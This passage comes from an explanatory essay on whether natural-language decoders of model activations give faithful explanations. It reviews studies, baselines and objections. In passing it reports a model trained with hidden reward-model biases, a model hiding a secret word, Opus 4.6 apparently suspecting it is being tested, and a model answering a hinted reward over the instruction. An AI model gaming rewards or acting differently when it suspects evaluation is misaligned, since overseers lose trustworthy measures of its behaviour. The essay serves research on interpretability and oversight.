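The decoder's own knowledge complicates this result. The verbalizer began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it had also learned about the Oxford study and could have mentioned it from memory. The activation oracles in the Taboo test couldn't have relied on memory in this way, because Karvonen and colleagues trained them on the original model before it learned the secret. On the other hand, an NLA for a later layer of the misbehaving model mentioned particular biases but not the grading system. If it began from the same weights, memory alone doesn't explain the difference.

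### A good reconstruction can come from a false explanation

The toy network from earlier, with activation (a, b) and output 3a, shows why a high reconstruction score isn't enough. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) and a verbalizer could write either of these explanations:

- a is 1 and b is 1, and the network bases its output on a.
- a is 1 and b is 1, and the network bases its output on b.

A reconstructor that extracts only the two values rebuilds (1, 1) perfectly from both explanations. The second is false, because the output doesn't depend on b.

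Šekrst and Geld make this objection to NLAs. An explanation might state that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation. The second part, true or false, affects the score only if it changes the reconstruction.

They support this with an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted individual claims from explanations. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction most. Deleting a false claim on a related subject did less harm, and deleting an unrelated false claim did least. Šekrst and Geld infer that the score rewards closeness to the right subject, and that truth helps only because true claims tend to be close. The proportion of false claims also stayed roughly constant during training, which would be surprising if the score strongly penalized them. All these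 claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about the model's reasoning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got better evidence by editing the explanations. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's text mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, converted both versions into activations, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's own activation. When the multiple was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and about half the time it used the new rhyme. Some completions were odd, and replacing the activation outright with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

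The word "mouse" was in the edited explanation, so the intervention might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment reduces this worry. A prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, could respond in the same way. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

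### Does the answer come from the activations?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether verbal decoders convey privileged information, meaning information available from a model's internal states but not from prompting it. They gave the same factual questions to a language model that saw the original text and no activations. These were its average scores:

| Method | What it received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
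|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA training | Activations for every token | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | One token's activation | 38% | 27% |
| No decoding | The original text | 64% | 68% |

Someone could therefore get these scores without looking inside the target model. The LatentQA decoder wasn't given the text, so it still had to get at least the subject of the question from the activations. But it could have recovered the words "United States" and then answered "dollar" from its own memory.

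To test whether this was possible, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. They then gave only the reconstructed text to a language model, which answered the currency questions correctly 82% of the time, compared with 79% for the LatentQA decoder. The language model did worse than the decoder on athletes' sports (76% against 84%), but the two were comparable on most subjects.

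The next test used facts that only the target model had learned. The researchers wrote biographies of invented people and trained the target on them. In one set, each person's characteristics fitted stereotypes about the name. The LatentQA decoder got the country of origin right 72% of the time, compared with 36% for a model given no activations. When the researchers shuffled the characteristics so that names no longer predicted them, the decoder's score fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original characteristics better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. With invented names and invented characteristics, the decoder scored zero on every question.

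Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also ran the reverse test, teaching the decoder facts about invented people that the target had never learned. A faithful decoder should have had nothing to report, but this one's answers matched the facts it had been taught between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Lucky guesses may explain the lowest figures, because each characteristic had at most ten possible values in the decoder's training data, but the highest are harder to explain by guessing.

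The choice of target may partly explain the zero scores. A model can learn a fact about a person and state it when asked, without the fact being easy to decode every time the person's name appears. In a related test with invented people, linear probes scored only 18–38%, about the same as the verbal decoders.

Karvonen and colleagues replied to the study by repeating the shuffled test with activation oracles. The prompt contained only a person's name, and the oracle had never learned the facts about that person. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% with the full training set. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, but the extra training made no clear difference. Karvonen and colleagues add that their target models answered open questions about these people correctly over 80% of the time but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions,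 so the models' knowledge may have been fragile.

Reconstructing the prompt can't explain these successes, or finding a secret word that no prompt contained, so the decoder must sometimes get more from the activations than the input text. But a 14% success rate is a poor reason to trust any single answer.

### Does a model explain itself better than another model does?

If a decoder's knowledge is the problem, it might help to use a copy of the target model as the decoder, since the copy knows the same things. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a model can learn to explain its own internal states more accurately than other models can. They trained several language models to explain Llama 3.1 8B.

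The main experiment used a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 directions for each layer. Each explainer received a direction and learned to write its published label. The researchers then tested it on new directions, on whole activations, and on the differences between pairs of activations. A language model judged how closely the labels for new directions matched the published ones. For the other two tests, the score was 100 times the correlation between the actual activity and the activity predicted from an explanation.

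| Explainer | New directions | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, from another family | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after aligning its activations | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the most similar known direction | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

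The target did better than Qwen3 and the much larger Llama, so greater ability didn't make up for being a different model. But the target's predecessor did as well as the target. The fifth row suggests why. Models of different sizes produce activations of different lengths, so the larger Llama needed a conversion from the target's activations to its own, and training that conversion in advance closed much of the gap between them. At least part of the target's advantage seems to come from representing information in the same way, which a closely related model can also do.

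Li, Guo and colleagues also found an advantage for self-explanation on two tasks with more definite answers. In one, an explainer had to predict how the target's output would change if an activation from "Rome is the capital of" replaced the corresponding one from "Paris is the capital of". In the other, it had to predict how the output would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. A researcher can check these predictions by making the change.

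The results for directions depend on the quality of the published labels, because a model that learns to reproduce a mistaken label is scored as correct. When the researchers scored the published labels and the target's own explanations by how well they predicted activity, the labels did slightly worse (43.3 against 45.1).

### Is a network that decodes its own states its own interpreter?

Self-explanation could mean that a model explains itself or that a trained copy explains the original. An NLA's verbalizer begins as a copy of the target, but training gives it different weights. It is therefore at most an outside interpreter, however closely it resembles the target. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their explainers aren't strictly explaining themselves either, because training changes the explainer while the target stays fixed.

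A model can also report on its own states while it runs. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Lindsey that when someone steers a language model by adding a vector to its activations, the model can sometimes report the steering and describe the concept involved. The later layers that produce this report respond to the added vector within the same run, so they are consumers of the state.

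This doesn't mean that the state gets its content from the report. If it did, the report could never be wrong, and it would make no sense to say that models succeed only sometimes. The regress would also return, because the states that produce the report would need reports of their own.

People's reports about themselves can be fluent but wrong. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2005 experiment in which Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the pictures. Many people failed to notice and explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. The researchers could recognize the mistake only because they had recorded the original choice. But in 2021, Rebouillat and colleagues found that people's reports drew on internal evidence about the decision as well as on misleading feedback, which mattered more when the internal evidence was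 weak.

Language models' reports could come from a similar mixture of sources. Models learn from human writing, which contains many descriptions of what it is like to suspect a trick or change one's mind. A model can therefore write convincingly about its own suspicion without using any state that corresponds to it. Lindsey's method is useful because the researcher knows which concept was added and can compare it with the report, but researchers have no such record for most of a model's ordinary states.

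### How checking can end

A doubtful explanation could lead to another kind of regress, in which a researcher uses a second language model to check what the first one wrote, then a third to check the second. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used language models to grade their decoder's explanations. They limited the problem by grading 186 explanations by hand for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, and found that the automatic grader agreed with them 97% of the time.

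Checking an explanation doesn't require an endless series of interpreters if the explanation has consequences that someone can observe without relying on another explanation. Researchers have three main ways to set up such a check.

**Planted facts.** In the Taboo test, the researchers knew that one model's secret word was "tree", so a simple program could check the oracle's answer. Such a test shows whether a decoder can recover a certain kind of information, but success with planted facts may not carry over to states that arise in ordinary training. Training a model on a narrow subject can leave unusually clear traces in its activations. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this effect in two of their tests by using models whose training data was 90% ordinary conversation. The test also can't show that the target was using the fact when the activation was recorded, and success is weaker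 evidence if the decoder learned the fact too.

Researchers can test an explanation of a network's activations by changing them and checking whether the output changes as predicted. An analysis by Lindsey and colleagues suggested that Claude Haiku 3.5 first represented Texas when it had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". No further interpreter had to confirm the explanation. But an intervention tests only the part of an explanation that led to the prediction, and a rival explanation may predict the same result. The intervention can also create an effect that the network doesn't normally show.

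A prediction can also be about something outside the network. After reading the NLA's text about the Russian reply, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English and left the answers in the original language. They later found training data of this kind. This confirms that the decoder's text had led them to a real cause, but not that every sentence it wrote about the model's reasoning was true.

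**Baselines without activations.** If a model that sees only the text does as well as the decoder, the decoder's score is no evidence that it gets information from the activations that isn't available from the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes this comparison in its tests. For example, one test asks a model to identify an essay writer's native language, first from the essay and then from the autoencoder's explanations of activations recorded while the target model was reading it. The test uses 32 versions of the question so that one poor phrasing doesn't make the baseline look weak.

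In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared NLAs with other ways of detecting harmful changes from further training. The NLAs beat a baseline that used only the model's outputs, but not the best methods designed for the task. Beating that baseline shows that the activations contributed something, but not how much the decoder added, so an oracle that inferred "Irish" from scattered clues could still beat it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest a sharper test that uses inputs the target and the decoder would answer differently. If the decoder changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, the new answer probably reflects information from the target.

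These checks are hardest to apply where verbal decoders would be most useful. Anthropic reports that NLA explanations showed signs of Opus 4.6 suspecting a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody planted this suspicion, and there is no record of what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic and added or subtracted a vector obtained from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. The signs of suspicion generally changed in the expected direction, although some differences for the realistic prompts were within the margin of error.

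Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks, or the usual format of a test, would change in the same way. This is a good objection to the comparison with real conversations and to the rewritten prompts, but a weaker one to the added vector, because that vector came from an explicit statement about testing. Even so, a model can represent the idea of a test without believing that it is in one. To distinguish the belief from the mere representation, researchers would have to predict what the model does differently when it holds the belief, and look for that behaviour.
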